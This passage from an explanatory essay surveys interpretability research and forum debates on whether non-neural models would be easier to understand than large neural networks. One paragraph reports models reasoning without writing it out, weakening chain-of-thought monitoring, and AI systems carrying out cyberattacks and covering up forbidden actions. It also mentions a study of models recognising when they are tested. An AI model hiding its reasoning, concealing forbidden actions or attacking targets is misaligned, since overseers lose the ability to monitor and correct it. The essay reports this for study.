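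Both neurons help represent most of the five features, so neither has a meaning of its own. To read the layer, a researcher has to find each feature's direction without knowing how many features there are. The difficulty comes from having more features than neurons and is not directly related to having more parameters than training examples.

### From stored examples to stored features

In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Tom Henighan and colleagues at Anthropic looked inside such a toy network as they gave it more training data. Their paper is the most direct link so far between double descent and what researchers find inside a model.

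The network receives 10,000 numbers, compresses them to two, and then tries to reconstruct the original 10,000:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a matrix with two rows and 10,000 columns, and b is a list of 10,000 adjustable constants. Each input number is a feature that is zero 99.9 per cent of the time, so a typical example has about ten active features. Because the experimenters made the data, they knew which features to look for.

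They plotted the two-dimensional middle layer in two ways. One plot shows the direction the network assigned to each feature, which is a column of W. The other shows where each training example ends up, which is Wx.

When the network is trained on only a few examples, it uses superposition to store whole examples instead of features. The features look disorderly when plotted, but the training examples sit at the corners of a regular polygon.

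This works because two examples share an active feature in only about one in a hundred pairs, and the network processes one example at a time, so each example behaves like a perfectly rare feature. Five examples of length 1 with no features in common can be placed 72 degrees apart at a distance a from the centre. When the network receives one of them, the signal for that example is a², and the signal for each of its two neighbours is 0.31a². The constants in b can cancel the neighbours' signal, and if a² is about 1.45, what remains reproduces the example exactly. With 100 examples, neighbours are only 3.6 degrees apart and a² has to be about 500, so memorising more examples in the same space requires much larger weights.

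A network that has memorised five examples outputs almost nothing when given a new input. Together the examples contain only about 50 of the 10,000 features, so a new input usually has none of those. The network's predictions are poor, but they add little error because they are so small.

With a lot of data, the two plots swap patterns. A few features form a regular polygon, while the training examples are scattered irregularly around the plane. The network represents features that also occur in new inputs instead of storing examples, so test error is lower.

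Between these two regimes, neither plot shows a clean pattern and test error peaks, probably because the examples now overlap. With 1,000 examples, each feature is active in about one of them on average, so nearly every new input contains pieces of several memorised examples. The large weights that kept those examples apart then produce large errors. Extra data makes the network worse before it makes it better, as with the transformers that translated worse after training on more sentences.

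Henighan and colleagues tracked the change by measuring how much of the middle layer's two dimensions each feature or example occupies alone. The examples take up most of the space when data are scarce, and the features do when data are plentiful.

In the first regime, the units of the network's structure are training examples, so someone who looked only for features would see disorder and might conclude that the network had no structure. Near the peak, neither features nor training examples work well as units for interpreting the network.

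A switch from storing examples to learning features can't explain double descent in general, because linear regression has a peak without learning any features. The network also has only two hidden units, has room for just a few of the 10,000 features, and is trained only to copy its input. We can't infer from it that a large language model stores common patterns as features and some rare passages as examples, though one might.

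### Reverse-engineered algorithms in small models

Researchers have worked out all or nearly all of the algorithm that some small networks use. The best-known example is a one-layer transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers modulo 113, described in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023).

The network represents each number as an angle, like the position of a clock hand. It combines the angles for the two inputs a and b and gives each possible answer c a score based on

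cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The score is highest when c is the correct answer. A single value of k would give nearby wrong answers almost the same score, so the network adds up the scores for several values of k, and the scores for wrong answers largely cancel out. To check this, Nanda's team removed the values of k that the network relied on, which ruined its answers. Removing the other values did no harm.

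This is among the most complete accounts of a trained network, but it may not apply to other networks. Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that networks with a slightly different design solve the same kind of problem by a different method.

In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied one narrow language skill in GPT-2 small, a model with roughly 120 million parameters. They examined how it completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They traced the answer, "Mary", mainly to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that move information between words.

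### Large language models in 2025 and 2026

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced individual answers in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To undo superposition, they trained a second network that replaces the neurons' activity with a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When they swapped those features for California ones, the answer changed to "Sacramento", as predicted, which is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate step. But the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

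The home page of Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where the company publishes this research, still states that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

Some newer tools aim only to show what a model is representing. They can reveal that it is representing Texas, for example, without explaining how it got there from Dallas. One such tool, the Jacobian lens, translates the activity in a middle layer of a language model into words. It measures how small changes in that layer would affect what comes later, averaged over many positions in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report an improved version that groups similar patterns of activity, computes a separate average for each group, and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, though they describe the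 work as preliminary.

The leading research groups have changed their goals accordingly. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how their team at Google DeepMind moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards practical safety problems on which they can measure progress. Nanda's talk about this change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, begins with Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises when it is being tested, which is useful to know even if most of the model remains unexplained.

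Anthropic's interpretability team also changed its priorities a year later. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim to fully understand a network's mechanisms by breaking it into interpretable components and describing how they interact. This has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that can help with safety within about 18 months.

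Lindsey's main reasons are about urgency. Developers often monitor a language model by reading the reasoning it writes out, but newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better at this than earlier Claude models. Claude and other systems have also carried out cyberattacks on real targets and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what was happening inside the model at the time. Anthropic now monitors its models using tools that translate internal activity into text, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

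The team's change of priorities is evidence that a complete account of a large network is far off. It is weaker evidence that one is impossible, because the team also had pressing reasons to work on something else.

### The lack of large non-neural models

One economist reduced a regression with 12,000 features to a rule that fits on one line, while well-funded teams have stopped seeking complete explanations of large language models. But these models differ in far more than their class. The regression had 15 inputs and 12 training examples and produced one number a month. A large language model learns from a large share of all published text and can write programs or translate poetry.

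A fair comparison would use models from different classes that perform the same task equally well. The closest example is modular arithmetic, which recursive feature machines learned too. They were somewhat easier to inspect because all their learned features were in one matrix, while even a one-layer transformer has several weight matrices. But they were still not readable at a glance, since researchers had to reorder the matrix for multiplication to see its structure.

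Nobody has trained a kernel machine or a tree ensemble that can do what a modern language model does, so researchers have no equivalent model to inspect. They have found that large networks are very hard to interpret, but they can't tell from inspection how much of the difficulty comes from the network and how much from everything it has learned.

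## Arguments about models of equal capability

There is no non-neural equivalent of a large language model to inspect, so people who disagree about whether one would be easier to understand have argued from small examples, theorems and expectations about larger systems. Much of the debate has taken place on the linked online forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

### "Giant inscrutable matrices"

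The phrase comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and expects advanced AI to kill everyone if development continues as it is. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), he writes that people have no idea what is going on inside a network's "giant inscrutable matrices". He says graphs of which words a transformer attends to don't help someone who needs to know whether it is planning to kill people. He adds that training acts only on outward behaviour, so developers have no general way to put a particular property inside a system or verify that it is there. In the online *Resources for Chapter 2* of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares contrast AIs that developers grow with software that programmers craft by hand.

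Yudkowsky's critics have had to guess what alternative he has in mind. In one reader's reconstruction, one module turns sense data into beliefs in a known format, another chooses actions, and a third scores outcomes against an explicit goal. The system might hold billions of beliefs, but an inspector would know where they were and how the system used them.

Yudkowsky himself gives a reason to doubt that a better format would be enough. He thinks the contents of GPT-3 would probably be alien even to someone who could see past the numbers, because the model doesn't use human concepts. A system with tidy modules could also learn concepts that people don't have.

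The belief that other models are more transparent than neural networks is older than large language models. MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013) quotes researchers who describe rule systems, decision trees and linear models as easy to interpret but limited in accuracy. They class support vector machines, a kernel method, as hard to interpret, along with neural networks. A forum post with the same title raises the question of whether these categories reliably predict transparency, since the same model of the world can be expressed in logic or as a Bayes net (a diagram of variables and the probabilities that link them).

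### The sprinkler without its labels

*Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, argues for the claim in its title. It starts with an example in the style of Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal networks. The season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on. Rain or the sprinkler can make the pavement wet, which makes it slippery.

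The model consists of these arrows and a table of probabilities for each variable. If every variable has two possible values, the five tables need only 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 + 2 = 11 numbers. The calculations never use the words "rain" or "sprinkler", so Wentworth replaces them with random strings without changing the model's content. With other names, the same arrows could describe how the season affects bedroom temperature and exercise, how both affect sleep, and how sleep affects work the next day.

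To find out what an unnamed node stands for, a researcher has to compare its values with events in the world, for example by checking whether it is on when it rains. The same is true of a neuron. Wentworth adds that labelling a node "tree" does nothing to show that it reliably represents trees. He suggests we may be lucky that neural networks come without labels, because labels can make people think they understand a model when they don't.

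This is right for anything a model has learned, but less convincing for parts that people build. If an engineer connects the rain variable to a rain gauge, the variable's name correctly describes its input. One commenter made a similar objection, that the important word in "deep learning" is "learning". A small neural network could also be readable if someone designed it by hand and chose a meaning for every neuron. The sprinkler diagram is readable because a person drew it, and a causal network learned from raw data would not have that advantage.

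Another commenter argued that structure is useful even without labels. Researchers would make great progress by discovering that a neural network was running a known inference algorithm on a huge Bayes net, even if they couldn't name any of its nodes. Anyone who uses a Bayes net directly knows the structure and the algorithm from the start. In the sprinkler model, for example, the arrows guarantee that the season affects the pavement only through the rain and the sprinkler.

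A reply partly accepted this but pointed out that Bayes nets and neural networks are both circuits, in which each part depends directly on only some of the others. The benefit also shrinks as the number of connections grows. The pavement has two causes, so its table has four entries, but a node with 20 two-valued causes needs a full table of 2²⁰ entries, or about a million, which nobody could take in at a glance.

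### Five parts or a trillion

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, agrees with the main point of Wentworth's post but thinks its title is too strong. In a comment, he supposes that some task takes N unlabelled parameters with deep learning but only M with probabilistic programming, which expresses models as programs with random choices. If M is 5 and N is 5,000, the probabilistic program is obviously easier to interpret. If M is a trillion and N is a quadrillion, hardly anyone could interpret either, and calling one more interpretable gives the wrong impression.

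The ratio is 1,000 in both cases, so the important difference is whether a person could examine all of the smaller model. At one minute per part, a person could examine 5 parts in five minutes and 5,000 in about two working weeks, but a trillion would take 1.9 million years.

This reasoning assumes that people examine the parts. If software could reliably label parts for a hundredth of a cent each, a trillion parts would cost $100 million and a quadrillion would cost $100 billion, so the ratio would matter again. Current tools aren't that reliable, but the point at which two models become equally hopeless to interpret depends on the tools as well as the models.

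One critic of Wentworth's post brought up modular addition. The transformer that Nanda's team studied adds numbers using cosines, whereas a programmer would write (a + b) % 113. The two give the same answers, and the program is far easier to read. Byrnes replied that the program is a poor guide because it has no unlabelled parameters, which he thinks is impossible for a system that copes with the real world. He suggested comparing an image classifier with 100 million weights to a Python program with five million lines and a million meaningless variable names. He expects the Python program to be only somewhat easier to understand.

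Modular addition is a case of exactly equal capability, and it proves that a network can be much harder to interpret than its task requires. Byrnes is probably right, though, that modular addition is not typical.

### Whether the difficulty comes from the domain

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn defends a stronger claim in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), arguing that much more readable alternatives probably don't exist and that the hope of finding them distracts people.

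Part of the argument is that general intelligence probably requires a huge number of simple, connected units. Distantly related animals became intelligent by packing in more neurons, and neural networks quickly overtook decades of specialised software for translation and image recognition. One reader objected that evolution works under constraints that engineers don't have. Animals move on legs, for example, but wheels are often more efficient. The history of software is better evidence, although it shows only that neural networks won, not that other methods could never work.

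1a3orn also argues that matrices are the easiest connected system to inspect. Biological neurons fire at different times, and measuring the strength of even one connection in analogue hardware could take a lot of work. In a digital network, a researcher can copy every weight and rerun any calculation. The comparison with brains is convincing, but Yudkowsky was hoping for something quite different from a brain.

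The most important argument here is that a model that predicts text well has to represent a great deal of the world, whatever its form, because people can write about anything that exists or could exist. 1a3orn predicts that any machine-learning model that matches transformers on perplexity will also be very hard to interpret at first. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent to choosing among ten equally likely words.

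Any kind of model certainly needs a minimum amount of space to store a million unrelated facts, just as it does to memorise random labels. But a model that must be large isn't necessarily hard to interpret. A printed list of a million labelled facts is just as large, and anyone can look up an entry in it.

A sympathetic reader agreed that inherently interpretable alternatives look doomed, but objected that networks also have problems of their own, such as superposition. 1a3orn accepted that the essay made interpretability sound too easy. Superposition concerns how a network stores information, so it is evidence that the domain isn't the only source of difficulty.

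Another reader thought it extremely likely that some possible model is simpler than GPT-4 and predicts text equally well. That is plausible, but it doesn't mean anyone could find such a model. Converting a trained network into another kind of model doesn't help either. Each hidden ReLU unit is either on or off for a given input, and once we know which units are on, the output is a linear function of the input. So we can turn the network into a decision tree that tests in turn whether each unit is on. The tree would compute exactly the same function, but with 50 hidden units it could need as many as 2⁵⁰ leaves, or about 10¹⁵, which would make it much harder to read.

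### Modular designs and hand-built knowledge

Several readers suggested keeping neural networks but dividing them into parts, such as one network for modelling the world and another for judging outcomes. Each might be easier to study if the two shared no training signals and only a little information could pass between them. 1a3orn supported the idea but expected limits to how far developers could take it.

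The readers disagreed about whether brains support modular design. One pointed out that the long-range wiring of the cortex is mostly in place before birth, which is why everyone's visual cortex is at the back of the head. Another replied that artificial networks have fixed wiring too, but can still learn very different functions by changing the strengths of the connections.

Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) at LawZero, a research organisation led by Yoshua Bengio, propose a "Scientist AI" that also relies on separation. A neutral estimator checks the output of a generator, and the system is meant to be highly intelligent but unable to have goals of its own. If this worked, an inspector could focus on checking that the separation held, without reading most of the system's knowledge. Their paper is a non-technical overview that explains the design but does not show that it works.

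Other readers defended hand-written knowledge. Chess programs played well with hand-written rules for evaluating positions before neural networks replaced those rules. One reader imagined a huge team writing a version of ChatGPT in Python, with a chess engine for chess, a syllable counter for poems and a long list of facts. If someone changed the entry for where penguins live from Antarctica to Canada, penguins would appear in the program's poems about Canada, and it might speculate that native Canadians used to eat them.

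Such a program would have as broad a domain as a language model but be much easier to inspect, so if one is possible, a broad domain alone doesn't make a model unreadable. However, the example depends on the disputed assumption that people can write down a language model's knowledge as separate, named facts and procedures.

### Short programs that learn

In *Glass box learners want to be black box* (May 2025), Cole Wyeth considers a different hope, that researchers might find a short, elegant algorithm for intelligence. Wyeth thinks such an algorithm probably exists but would look like noise once it had learned enough. The code that trains a transformer is also fairly simple, but the weights it produces are complex.

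Byrnes agreed in a comment, but his reason was the complexity of the world. He developed the point that August in *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?* (Byrnes, 2025), where he asks whether the source code that people write for an advanced AI would include facts such as "tires are usually black". If so, it would also need to cover muddy tyres, tyres of other colours and countless other details, which would make it too long for anyone to understand. Byrnes mentions Cyc, a project that spent decades encoding common sense by hand. If the source code doesn't include such facts, it must describe a learning algorithm that discovers them. That algorithm might be short and clear, but GPT-3 is hard to understand even though the algorithm that produced it was also short and clear.

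The dilemma gives good reason to doubt that people could read a capable system from top to bottom, but weaker reason to doubt that a learning algorithm could store what it learns in a known format. One reader described an algorithm that produces concepts, perhaps a billion of them, each with a known structure and a known job. Decision trees are a small example. A tree learns its questions from data, but we know before training that each question will compare a named input with a number.

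Wyeth also argues from compression. A file compressed as far as possible looks like random noise, so if learning is a form of compression, a very good learner should end up looking like noise too. Trained networks are far from this limit, since Lotfi's group compressed them to a small fraction of their original size. The argument may apply to an ideal learner, but it doesn't explain why current networks are hard to interpret.

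### Legg's theorem

Wyeth also cites a theorem from Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) about programs that read a sequence of zeros and ones and predict the next digit. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg measures the complexity of a sequence or predictor by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program for it.

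The theorem is that any predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have complexity of at least n − c, where c is a constant that doesn't depend on n.

The proof constructs a sequence in which a given predictor p gets every digit wrong. We run p on the digits written so far, starting with none, write down the opposite of its prediction, and repeat. For example, suppose p predicts whichever digit has been more common so far, and predicts 0 if there is a tie. The construction then gives 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The program that writes this sequence contains p and a few extra instructions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than p. Every simple predictor therefore fails on some simple sequence. If a predictor never fails on sequences of complexity up to n, its own complexity can't be much less than n.

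So no short computer program can learn every pattern, even with unlimited time and data. But the theorem is about learning *all* sequences up to a given complexity. A trivial program that always predicts 0 can learn a sequence that starts with a billion random digits and continues with zeros forever. Predicting a single complex source, such as human text, may not require a complex predictor in Legg's sense.

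The theorem also doesn't imply that a short learning algorithm becomes complicated as it learns, because Legg measures the program's complexity before it sees any data and doesn't count anything it stores later. He concludes that if a sequence requires a complex predictor, the predictor must contain information that it couldn't have learned from the sequence. The theorem therefore implies that a short learner can't learn to predict some sequences, but not that what it does learn will be unreadable.

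Wyeth applies the theorem to a trained language model, which can pick up new patterns from its input. The weights are then part of the predictor, so they count towards its size. If the model could learn every sequence of complexity up to n, it would have to take up about n bits. But no one has shown that language models can do this for any large n, so the theorem doesn't explain why they have billions of weights.

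The sequences that force a predictor to be complex are extremely slow to compute. Legg proves that a single predictor of fixed size can learn any sequence whose n-th digit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to produce, for all large enough n. That predictor is useless in practice because, to predict the digit after the first 100, it tries every program of up to 100 bits and runs each for 2¹⁰¹ steps, about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps in total. A practical predictor has to be much faster, and that may only be possible if it stores a great deal of learned knowledge. This is a plausible reason for large models, but the theorem doesn't establish it.

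Complex things can still be easy to read. A long encyclopaedia is complex because no short program could reproduce it, but people read it easily. Legg does prove that beyond some n, which he puts at around 1,000, no consistent system of axioms can be used to prove that a given program learns every sequence of complexity up to n. This limits proofs of universal learning ability, but it doesn't rule out proving other things about a program, such as that it always stops.

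### Programs made from human-designed parts

Program synthesis is probably the best case for a readable alternative. A computer searches for a program that fits the data, using a language that people designed. Brenden Lake and colleagues used this approach for handwritten characters, which their system builds out of pen strokes. The system learns the particular strokes, but its designers know what kind of thing each part of the program represents.

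A researcher in probabilistic programming defended this approach in the comments on Wentworth's post. The researcher expects it to lose accuracy on low-level visual patterns, but perhaps not on things with a clear arrangement of parts, such as furniture. Another comment listed large symbolic models that work well: the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan and the GLEAMviz epidemic simulator. Perhaps no single person understands all of such a model, but people can find the part they need and change it.

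These examples show that a system can be large, useful and organised in a way that people understand. But people wrote them, and the commenter concedes that program synthesis is far from able to produce such systems. Unity also doesn't have to contain knowledge of etiquette or mathematical intuition. Byrnes accepts that synthesised programs for handwriting are readable, but doubts that a model of the whole world would be, since it might be a billion times more complicated. He asks how anyone would automatically find English names for the physicist Edward Witten's intuitions about mathematics. He expects a deep network to be even harder to interpret, but regards both as serious problems.

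*Position Paper* (2019) proposed learning systems that write readable source code. The proposal did not yet have a proof of concept, and the paper suggested that simple, densely commented code might require general AI. Language models can now write commented code, so producing readable text is no longer the main obstacle. It is much harder to produce a program that matches a language model's capability without relying on the model.

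### Restricting how a system is built

Another approach is to build the system so that people can prove the properties they care about, without trying to understand everything about it. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, compares this with autopilot software. Engineers who need guarantees about how a system will behave choose a very different architecture from engineers who want a quick solution.

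A reply to Byrnes's post makes the same point with the Collatz rule: halve a number if it is even, triple it and add one if it is odd, and repeat. When the reply appeared in 2025, mathematicians had tried for decades to prove that this always reaches 1. An arbitrary program could contain a loop like this, and nobody would know whether it always stops. But a programmer who ends every loop after at most 1,000 steps can easily prove that the program stops. (Another reader pointed out that computers had checked every starting number up to 2⁷¹, which covers any number that fits in 64 bits.)

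Restrictions can also give useful guarantees about neural networks. If every weight in a ReLU network is zero or positive, raising an input can never lower the output. A lender using such a network could be certain that a higher income would never lower an applicant's score, without knowing what any hidden unit represents. So whether a model's construction is restricted is a different question from whether it is a neural network.

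The harder problem is stating the right property to prove. Byrnes notes that nobody can prove what an advanced AI will do in the real world, because no formal system fully describes the real world. We can limit a planning program to ten steps ahead and know exactly what that limit means, but we don't know how many steps a dangerous plan takes.

### Measurements that could settle the dispute

Researchers could test these arguments before any non-neural model matches the best language models. They could compare models on text simple enough for a synthesised program or a Bayes net to match a small transformer's perplexity, then repeat the comparison with more varied text. The table lists what they could measure and what each side should expect.

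| Measurement at equal perplexity | If the domain causes most of the difficulty | If the model's structure matters greatly |
|---|---|---|
| Number of unlabelled parts | Soon too large to examine in every model | Stays small enough to examine in the structured model |
| Time experts need to recover hidden labels | Similar for every model | Much shorter for the structured model |
| Effect of editing one fact | Similar errors and side effects in every model | Related answers change and others don't, mainly in the structured model |

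The second test would require models whose parts have known meanings, so that the experimenters could remove the names and check the experts' answers. Wentworth's argument implies that labelled diagrams should lose most of their advantage in this test. His critics should expect the arrows and the known inference algorithm to save the experts a lot of time.

The experimenters should also record how much extra data and computing power the structured model needs to reach the same perplexity. If these requirements rise steeply as the text becomes more varied, a readable alternative may be possible in principle but impractical to build.
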